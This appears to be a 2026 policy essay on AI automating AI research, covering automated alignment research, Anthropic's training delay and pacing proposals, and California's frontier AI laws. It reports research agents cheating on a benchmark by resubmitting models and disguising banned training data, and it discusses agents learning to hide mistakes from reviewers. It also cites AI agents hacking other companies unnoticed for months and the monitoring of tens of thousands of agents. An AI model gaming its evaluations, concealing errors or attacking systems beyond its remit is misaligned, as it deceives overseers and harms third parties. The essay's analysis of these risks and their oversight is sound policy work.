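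Planners can still use the order in which they expect capabilities to arrive as a warning system. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that could trigger if-then commitments. It leaves out some others because one of the six should give early warning of them. For instance, AI that could run research projects in many fields might bring many different dangers, and the paper concentrates on AI research as the field to watch. Such a warning is useful only if the time between the arrival of the two capabilities is longer than the time needed to put the safeguard in place.

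### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated them on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement).

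In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that AI "leads" at level 4, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction.

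Claude did the grading, so an independent team might reach different ratings. The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

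Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that their labour was accelerated by about 1.55 times. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic thought in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated progress for October at about twice the historical rate. Some of these figures describe the output of individual employees and others the progress of the whole company, so they can't be read as a single trend.

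Research that doubles in speed does not necessarily keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. More capable AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable still, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

They assume, as a rough calibration, that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. If so, developers have to double their effort with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress from slowing. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the acceleration to sustain itself, that 4.5-point gain alone has to double research effort, which means raising research productivity by about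 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between a Claude model from early 2025 and a recent one. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's estimate of a 1.55-fold gain would give only about 3% per point by the same arithmetic. But both results are averages over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the current gain could be well above the average. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

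They suggest that the feedback loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, so progress could accelerate first in programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while AI's ability to do most other work improves more slowly. In that case, the labour ministry would have more time after a speed-up in AI research than TheZvi expects.

The acceleration could also stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, training would still need half as much computation as before, and the gains would stop until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A stall would give safety research time to catch up, but a company in the middle of a spurt could not easily tell how long it would last. CSET's *When AI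 Builds AI* similarly concludes that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### Safety research that AI can do

AI agents can already do one kind of safety research quite well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small AI models. These included sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and stating something the model knows to be false.

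Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on several tests and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions. For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another test that the agents did not know about. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

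Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

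The experiment closest to the company's plan had a weaker model improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the early version's score on that same audit, so the 65% may overstate how safe that version would be in other situations.

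A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in a few it disguised training data that the rules banned. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as the best.

All of this depended on having tests that could measure the behaviour. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the most important safety research lacks such tests. Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, measuring its performance and trying again, but they cannot safely give a very capable model the chance to turn against its users to see whether it would. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves.

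People often make such judgements badly. Agents trained on human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so most of the remaining mistakes will be ones that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if no agent deliberately deceives anyone.

Combining many results is also hard. Suppose five tests each fail to detect a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if all five rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, they will all miss the model in at least one case in 20. Agents that are copies of the same model are particularly likely to share assumptions. A company could therefore be far too confident even with thousands of sound studies.

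Cheap AI labour might help safety research more than capabilities research, at least where people or tests can check the safety results quickly. Anthropic notes that safety research often needs less computation. Capabilities research needs many large experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. If the supply of chips limits capabilities research, adding AI researchers won't speed it up much.

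The evidence suggests that AI began to automate measurable safety research at about the same time as capabilities research, but that it will probably not be able to judge reliably whether a new model is safe until later. Despite their results, Chen and colleagues worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability. Their training runs took half an hour, while some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days. OpenAI says it cannot assume safety will keep pace.

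### The head start over open models

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download and run it. As with a stolen model, no company can control how people use it. The most capable models have usually been closed, which gives defenders time before open models catch up.

The length of this head start matters more to defenders than the date it begins. Suppose, with invented figures, that open models match a closed model's hacking ability ten months after its developer first has it. The developer tests the model for two months before giving software suppliers access. The suppliers then need three months to find and fix flaws in their software, and their customers need another four to install the updates. The customers finish a month before open models catch up, whether the ten months begin in 2027 or 2032. If open models catch up in only five months,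 the suppliers have just enough time to fix the flaws, but hardly any customers will have installed the updates.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. This suggests that defenders' head start has grown, but its length in months also depends on how fast open models improve. If a closed model is ten points ahead and open models gain 15 points a year, they need eight months to match it, or four if they improve twice as fast. The gap in hacking ability may also be larger or smaller than the gap in general performance.

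If only the leading companies can automate research, their head start over open developers could lengthen, because they would reach each capability earlier while open developers continued at their old pace. But if open developers can use equally good research agents, the head start may not last. Thieves could also end it early by copying the leading companies' model weights.

Defenders also cannot use a head start they don't know about. Clymer and colleagues therefore count a government's time to prepare from when a company discloses a dangerous capability until that capability spreads. When they wrote in 2025, official institutes in the US and UK tested models only before their release to outsiders. A company that spent eight months using a model for its own research could use up most of the ten months before any government tested the model.

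### Can a company choose the order?

The two research capabilities may arrive in the same model, since an agent that can design a training method to make a model more honest can probably design one to make it better at programming. If so, the expected gap between their arrival dates is zero, and a forecaster has a 50% chance of correctly predicting which comes first, however closely the errors in the two forecasts are correlated.

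Even if both abilities arrive on the same day, the research takes months, and the company chooses how to divide its agents between the two kinds. It can therefore decide which to finish first without knowing when the abilities will arrive. Suppose the agents can do 100 units of research a month. The next model needs 600 units of capabilities research, and making it safe needs 300 units of safety research. If the company puts 12% of its agents on safety, the model is ready after about seven months, but the safety work takes 25. If it puts a third of them on safety, both take nine months, which delays the model by about two months. If the agents become twice as fast, all of these periods halve, but the company still has to put a third of them on safety to finish both together.

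Anthropic has published how it divided computation between safety work and other AI research for one week in July. Safety work received about 6% of all computation used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computation that AI drove, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If the AI-driven computation is part of that research and development total, computation for safety was about twice as likely to be AI-driven as computation for other research. One week is a short sample, and computation is a poor measure of effort if safety research needs less of it. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether 12% is enough, because that depends on how much safety work remains.

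Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how quickly they are automating safety research compared with capabilities research, using tests of their models and surveys of their staff. A company that saw safety research falling behind could then move agents or people to it.

Moving agents helps only with research that agents can do. Suppose that, in the example above, people have to check the safety results, which takes ten months however many agents the company uses. The company then can't finish the safety work within nine months by reassigning agents. It could hire more reviewers, but it would have to train them first. Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic, where about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the main internal platform in August. Mint reports that monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated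 review, and passed about 50 of them to people.

A company's choice also doesn't bind its competitors. If a rival puts all its agents on capabilities research, it will have the more capable model after six months instead of nine, but will have done no safety work. The first company can then share its safety methods and hope the rival uses them, or move its own agents back to capabilities research to keep up. If it continues to put safety work first, it may still have to slow capabilities research while people check that work, for example by limiting how much research its newest models do.

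## Pauses of fixed length: Anthropic's delayed training run and proposed law

Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It had also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented such steps as a start towards following a law he wants for all leading AI companies.

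Pressure for a slowdown had grown since the summer. In July, more than 1,100 employees of these companies, including Amodei, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

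In September, Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on a pace, and that the United States seek coordination with China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time to make AI safer. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

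In the November essay, Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment with human values. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

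The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. Mathur also reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considers typical of AI-driven searches across the industry.

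The six-week delay is a minimum. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the pause could end when the company decides it is ready rather than on a fixed date. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei describes the hold-ups in launching models as "costly delays".

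Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. But the company had already told investors in its October 26 listing filing that it had delayed pre-training "for more than a month". False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

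### A rule that does not wait for a test result

Under a threshold rule, a company stops when a test suggests that a model has become dangerous. A pause of fixed length applies whatever the tests show, so nobody has to forecast when a model will cross a threshold or agree on how to measure the crossing. The unclear results of Anthropic's biology tests and METR's broad estimate of its progress do not affect a six-week delay. A company also cannot shorten the pause by reading an ambiguous result in its own favour.

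A fixed pause delays the company even when nothing is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-week pause costs 300 million, that one new model in ten has a fault that would do 10 billion in damage, and that staff find 60% of such faults during the pause. The pause then prevents 600 million of expected damage, twice its cost. If a good test catches nine faults in ten before the pause begins, only one model in a hundred still has a fault, and the pause prevents only 60 million. Fixed pauses are therefore most useful against dangers that nobody can test for well.

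Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait between model generations than Anthropic's own 14 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the wait would initially last 60 to 90 days and that a qualified agency could extend it. As under Anthropic's rule, a company could still use its new model for safety and security work.

This wait would still require some measurement, because it would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. But comparing two models on the same tests is easier than finding out whether either could help someone build a weapon. A company might try to avoid the wait by training several slightly better models instead of one much better one.

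Somebody also has to check that the company keeps the new model away from capabilities research. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but Tech Trenches objects that he does not say whether anyone will check the 14 days or record which tasks used the model. For now, Anthropic decides which work counts and enforces the restriction itself. Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments.

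In addition to a waiting period, Amodei's proposed law would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for these thresholds and would leave them to a government agency, which would face the same measurement problems as the companies.

### How much progress a pause holds back

The length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, according to METR figures cited in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The comparison of pauses below assumes that rate.

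| Length of pause | Share of a doubling | Growth in time horizon over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.11 | 8% |
| Six weeks | 0.34 | 27% |
| 60 days | 0.49 | 41% |
| 90 days | 0.74 | 67% |

If Anthropic would otherwise have had a model with a 100-hour time horizon on a given day, a six-week delay leaves it with a model with a time horizon of about 79 hours on that day, and it reaches 100 hours six weeks later. A single delay moves every later date back by the same amount but does not slow the growth.

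A wait after every generation does slow growth, but by less than its length suggests, because staff continue their research with the previous model. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of W days costs

W × (1 − 1/k)

days of progress. Suppose k is 1.5. A 90-day wait then costs 30 days, or about a quarter of a doubling, and Anthropic's 14 days cost fewer than five. If the new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would cost 81 days. The same rule thus has little effect while AI is a modest help and a large one when a model could take over most of the research, even if nobody notices that point arriving. Once the wait ended, though, the company could do a year's worth of research at the old speed in about five weeks.

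The wait also gives safety researchers the first use of each model. In the earlier example of a company dividing its agents, the agents did 100 units of research a month, and the safety work needed 300. At that rate, the new model's agents could finish the work in a 90-day wait if all of them did safety research. In 14 days they would do less than a sixth of it, and people would still have to check the results.

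### What Anthropic can finish in six weeks

The public goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap give some idea of how long its safeguards take. Anthropic (2026) last updated the current goals on October 19. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the finished and abandoned ones.

| Goal | Anthropic set it | Finished, or target | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | February 19, 2026 | March 29, 2026 | 5 weeks |
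| Inventory and first cost estimate for extreme security | April 2, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | 26 weeks |
| Automated search for ways round the misuse filters | February 19, 2026 | October 6, 2026 | 33 weeks |
| Security improvements across the company | By May 5, 2026 | July 1, 2027 (target) | At least 60 weeks |

Only the report took less than six weeks. Anthropic had originally allowed about six weeks for the inventory too, but postponed it so the staff could work on the company-wide improvements. In May it doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one to two years. Such networks are an important part of RAND's highest security level. By October Anthropic had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

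A short delay is more useful for finishing projects that are already under way. Anthropic aims to meet two other goals by January 1, 2027. One is a system that needs little or no human help to investigate cyberattacks by users, and the other is a central record of all critical AI development, which AI searches for theft, sabotage and misbehaviour. If Anthropic meets both targets, these systems will be in place when the new model's pre-training begins, whereas they would not have been in November.

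The company-wide security improvements are due six months later, and Anthropic aims to complete only "a strong majority" of them. It also considers it plausible that its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If it does so that early, the main security work could be several months late, and a six-week delay would make up only part of that time.

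Outsiders can check in July whether Anthropic says it has met its security goal, but they have no comparable target for alignment, one of the two reasons for the delay. In October, the company retired its only dated alignment goal while it considered which goals would be most effective.

Some testing has become much faster. The automated search in the table matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, while a public competition had taken weeks to months. A company could run such a test several times during a 14-day wait. But this test checks whether users could get past the filters against biological weapons, and a similar test of a model's own aims may be much harder to build.

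The roadmap also contains two policy goals. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments can support embedded evaluators. By January 15, 2027, it will publish options for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Its existing policy proposals mainly concern dangerous systems, but it now thinks speed could become an important risk if automated research outpaces safety work and government. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has said falling short of its roadmap goals would "reflect poorly" on it.

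### Too short, unfair or unnecessary?

In September, Amodei wanted extra years, and six weeks is only about a ninth of one. If each wait delays progress by 30 days, gaining a full year would take about twelve model generations. The blogger TheZvi calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that the company can build AI safely, or would notice if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it.

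Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is little evidence of the essay's effect. It also mentions a longer delay, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June.

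Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks. TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses the critic Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which includes the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei accepts in a footnote to his essay that a company that isn't in the lead can still influence its rivals' safety practices, though less powerfully. That weakens the case against pausing unilaterally, but a rival that ignores the example could still release a dangerous model.

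A law would slow all the leading American companies together, so none would lose its place to another. But Chinese companies could catch up if they did not wait too. A six-month lead would last for two waits if each delayed the American companies by the full 90 days, or six if each delayed them by 30. TheZvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the danger from China is manageable.

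Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that any market leader would like its competitors to stop catching up, but judges Anthropic's leaders sincere. Amodei would exempt smaller companies from the proposed law, but a small company trying to join the leaders would eventually face the same costs with far less money.

Other critics think such limits are unnecessary. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written before the November essay by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. Its author worries that fear of runaway self-improvement will lead to rules against the ordinary use of AI to improve AI, harming economic growth and national security. Amodei also distinguishes AI that assists researchers from AI that builds its successor alone, but his waiting period would restrict both. Some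 sceptics quoted in the piece attribute Anthropic's faster progress mainly to its rapidly growing spending on computation. If they are right, k is close to one, and the wait would do little good or harm.

Congress would also need time to pass the law. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's proposed speed limit has no bill text, sponsor or committee yet. The EU took eight months just to amend its AI Act. If Anthropic's models can automate research in early 2027, any waiting period in force by then will almost certainly be voluntary.

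## California's frontier AI laws: uncertainty as a reason to wait or to act

Congress has not set binding rules for the most advanced AI models, but California has been arguing over such rules since 2024. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, partly because he wanted more evidence about where AI was heading. In September 2026, he ordered a study of several tougher measures, including one from the vetoed bill, because "the stakes are too high to wait or delay action", as quoted in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Nobody could date a dangerous capability in either year, but Newsom treated that uncertainty as a reason to wait in 2024 and as a reason to act in 2026.

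### From a veto to a proposed shutdown power

SB 1047 would have required any company that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols, according to TheZvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. Developers would also have had to report incidents within 72 hours (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*) and be able to shut a model down completely (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). These rules were in effect based on the assumption that a large model might become dangerous at any time, so developers would have needed safeguards before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous.

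In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor objected that small, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He did not define the phrase, which seems to mean measuring how AI's abilities are developing and fitting the rules to the results. He also called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and pointed to guidance that a federal institute was still writing, so he evidently thought the state had time.

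In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis and said that leading AI experts had helped write it. He added that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It outlined an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. This approach doesn't require knowing when AI will cross a capability threshold, but it assumes that officials will have time to use what they learn.

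The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed that September, turned much of the approach into law. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and respond to them. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally. The law leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies.

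The legislature wrote that models from smaller companies might later become dangerous and that more legislation might then be needed. It therefore regulated the largest developers immediately and chose to wait on the rest.

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 requires the state to set criteria for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. Neither law requires a company to commission an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, although an audit may help a company that is later sued over harm from its model.

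AB 1405 gave the state until January 1, 2029, to set up the registry, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Nine days after signing the bill, Newsom moved the deadline up to December 1, 2027. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites recent incidents as the reason, including AI agents hacking other companies, sometimes unnoticed for months. The order contains no forecast of when something worse might happen.

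The order also gave state agencies two months to work with national experts and recommend stronger laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they proposed mandatory independent testing, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. The legislature returns on December 7.

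| Measure | Main content | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety protocols, ability to shut models down, incident reports within 72 hours | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days | In force since 2026 |
| SB 813 | Criteria for independent safety assessors | Criteria due by May 1, 2027 |
| AB 1405 | Registry of AI auditors | Registry due by December 1, 2027; ban on unregistered auditors from 2029 |
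| November 2026 proposals | Mandatory testing, shutdown orders, incident reports within 48 hours | Not yet law |

A power to shut models down has been proposed again, nearly 26 months after the veto, but the legislature still has to pass it.

### The case for waiting

A legislature can usually delay a rule by a year and still pass it, but it cannot recover the money that companies have spent complying with a bad rule. If legislators expect to learn something useful in the meantime, waiting has a value that economists call *option value*.

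Suppose, with invented figures, that a state can choose between two sets of safety rules and that only one will suit the AI systems of the next decade. Legislators think each is equally likely to be the right one, and in two years they will know which it is. Either set costs companies 2 billion to comply with. If legislators choose now, there is an even chance that they choose wrongly, and companies will then have to spend another 2 billion to switch. The expected waste is 1 billion. Choosing now also has only an even chance of protecting anyone during the two years. It is worthwhile only if

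½ × p × D > 1 billion,

where p is the probability of a crossing in those two years and D is the loss that the right rules would prevent. If D is 40 billion, p has to be above 5%. A legislator could therefore take the danger seriously and still decide to wait.

AI has changed fast enough to make early rules risky. The EU, for example, had to add general-purpose models to its AI Act during negotiations. The biology model ESM3 also gives some support to Newsom's worry about small, specialised models.

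The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two audit laws on similar grounds, arguing that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reports. The EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems because the standards were late. SB 813 reduces the problem by letting companies reuse assessments they have prepared for similar requirements, though Mondaq notes that someone must first check them for gaps.

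Rules can also become hard to remove once other programs depend on them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the November recommendations include a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If mandatory audits proved useless, a legislature that abolished them would also have to find new funding for CalCompute.

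Option value can also favour acting. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to build on wild land. They found that planners who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to build, because they cannot undo it. A company cannot undo publishing a model's weights either. A law that delays publication keeps that choice open, though the law itself may be hard to reverse.

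### The evidence has to arrive in time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of international experts, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Singer and colleagues see the same dilemma in California.

Waiting for evidence is safe only if the evidence arrives early enough for the state to act on it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued for creating a legal framework before anyone had observed a dangerous capability, on the assumption that legislation might take 24 months. California's experience with audits suggests that this is about right, or slightly optimistic. The experts recommended outside evaluation in June 2025, and the auditors' registry is due 30 months later, in December 2027. Even then,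 audits will be voluntary unless the law changes.

Lead time also changes the example of the two sets of rules. If new rules take two years to have any effect, even rules passed today will come too late for a crossing in the first two years. A state that waits two years for evidence won't have working rules until four years from now, so waiting makes a difference only if the crossing comes in the third or fourth year. Toby Ord's forecast implies an average chance of about 4% a year, or 8% for those two years, so acting now is worth ½ × 8% × 40 billion, or 1.6 billion. That is more than the 1 billion of expected waste, so the state should act. The expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute implies a chance of about 1.5% a year, or 3% for the two years, so acting now is worth only 0.6 billion and the state should wait.

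Waiting alone may not produce the missing evidence. The laboratory trial of biological risk that Anthropic supported had ambiguous results, and outsiders see much of the other evidence only if a company publishes it or a law requires disclosure.

A reporting law can therefore be worth passing even if legislators don't yet know which safeguards companies need. Suppose they have a 30% chance of learning which rules are right within two years, and mandatory reporting raises this to 80%. If they don't learn, they choose blindly and waste $1 billion on average. The 50-point increase then saves $500 million in expectation, not counting any harm the law might prevent. Such a law has option value because it costs little and improves the later decision.

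Whether SB 53 produces enough evidence depends on its definition of a *critical safety incident*. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count even if no one is injured, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The threshold for property damage is $1 billion. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as a high bar. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may not have met it, though the companies made the attack public anyway.

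Newsom's order asked for a wider definition that would cover the recent incidents. CalMatters reports that the November recommendations would also require developers to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development. That information would help officials watch for an acceleration in AI research, which they could not detect from accident reports.

The state must also publish what it learns in a useful form. From January 2027, the emergency office will report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. The public has no right to see the individual reports, though the office can pass them on to legislators. A company that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

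Audits should provide evidence that companies would not volunteer, but auditors who want repeat business may avoid awkward findings. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The November report suggests state officials could assign auditors to companies. It also recommends protecting contractors and former employees who report dangers.

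A less prominent law would help the labour ministry planning its income scheme. According to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), employers must now disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. Without these disclosures, a ministry that ties part of its scheme to such layoffs would have to guess their cause from employment statistics. On the same day, Governor Newsom signed another law that requires gene-synthesis companies to check their customers and orders. That law reduces the danger from people who want to make a pathogen, with or without AI, so legislators did not have to predict when AI would be able to help such people.

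Legislators can also shorten the lead time by creating powers before they need them. If California passes the shutdown power in 2027, an official will be able to order a shutdown in an emergency without waiting two years for a new law. Companies would also have to show in advance that they could carry out the order. But the state can only order a shutdown if it knows that something has gone wrong, so the power depends on the reporting rules and would not have helped against agents that worked unnoticed for months.

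### When a wider forecast strengthens the case for acting

Greater uncertainty about when AI will cross a capability threshold often strengthens the case for spending money now, though it may seem to weaken it.

Suppose safeguards will be ready in five years. If the crossing comes first, the loss in billions is the square of the number of years by which they are late, because the damage spreads faster the longer people go without protection. If everyone knows that the crossing will come in year five, the safeguards are just in time and the loss is zero. Now suppose there are even odds that it will come in year two or year eight. The average date is still year five, but the expected loss is

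½ × 3² + ½ × 0 = 4.5 billion.

If AI capabilities cross the threshold in year two, the safeguards are three years late and the loss is 9 billion. If they cross it in year eight, the safeguards are three years early, but that extra time doesn't make up for the delay in the first case.

A large expected loss is a reason to act only if acting reduces it. The table shows the loss, in billions, by when safeguards are ready.

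| Safeguards ready in | Crossing certain in year 5 | Even odds of year 2 and year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Year 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Year 6 | 1 | 8 |

If the date is certain, starting a year later costs 1 billion, and finishing a year sooner saves nothing. With the wider forecast, starting a year later costs 3.5 billion, and finishing a year sooner saves 2.5 billion. A state that is less sure of the date therefore has more reason to start now and work quickly.

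The result depends on how the loss grows. A wider forecast can weaken the case for acting if the loss is the same however late the safeguards are, as it might be if a thief needs to steal only one model. Suppose that loss is 9 billion. If the crossing is certain to come in year six, safeguards that are ready in year five prevent all of it. If there are even odds of year three and year nine, they prevent it only half the time, so starting now is worth 4.5 billion instead of 9.

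Being early can also cause losses, for example if AI changes so much that companies have to rebuild safeguards they have never used. If the loss from being early also grows with the square of the time, at the same rate as the loss from being late, the best time to be ready is the average date, year five, however wide the forecast is. With even odds of year two and year eight, the best time moves to year six if being early is twice as bad as being late by the same amount. If being late is ten times as bad as being early, the best time is in about two and a half years.

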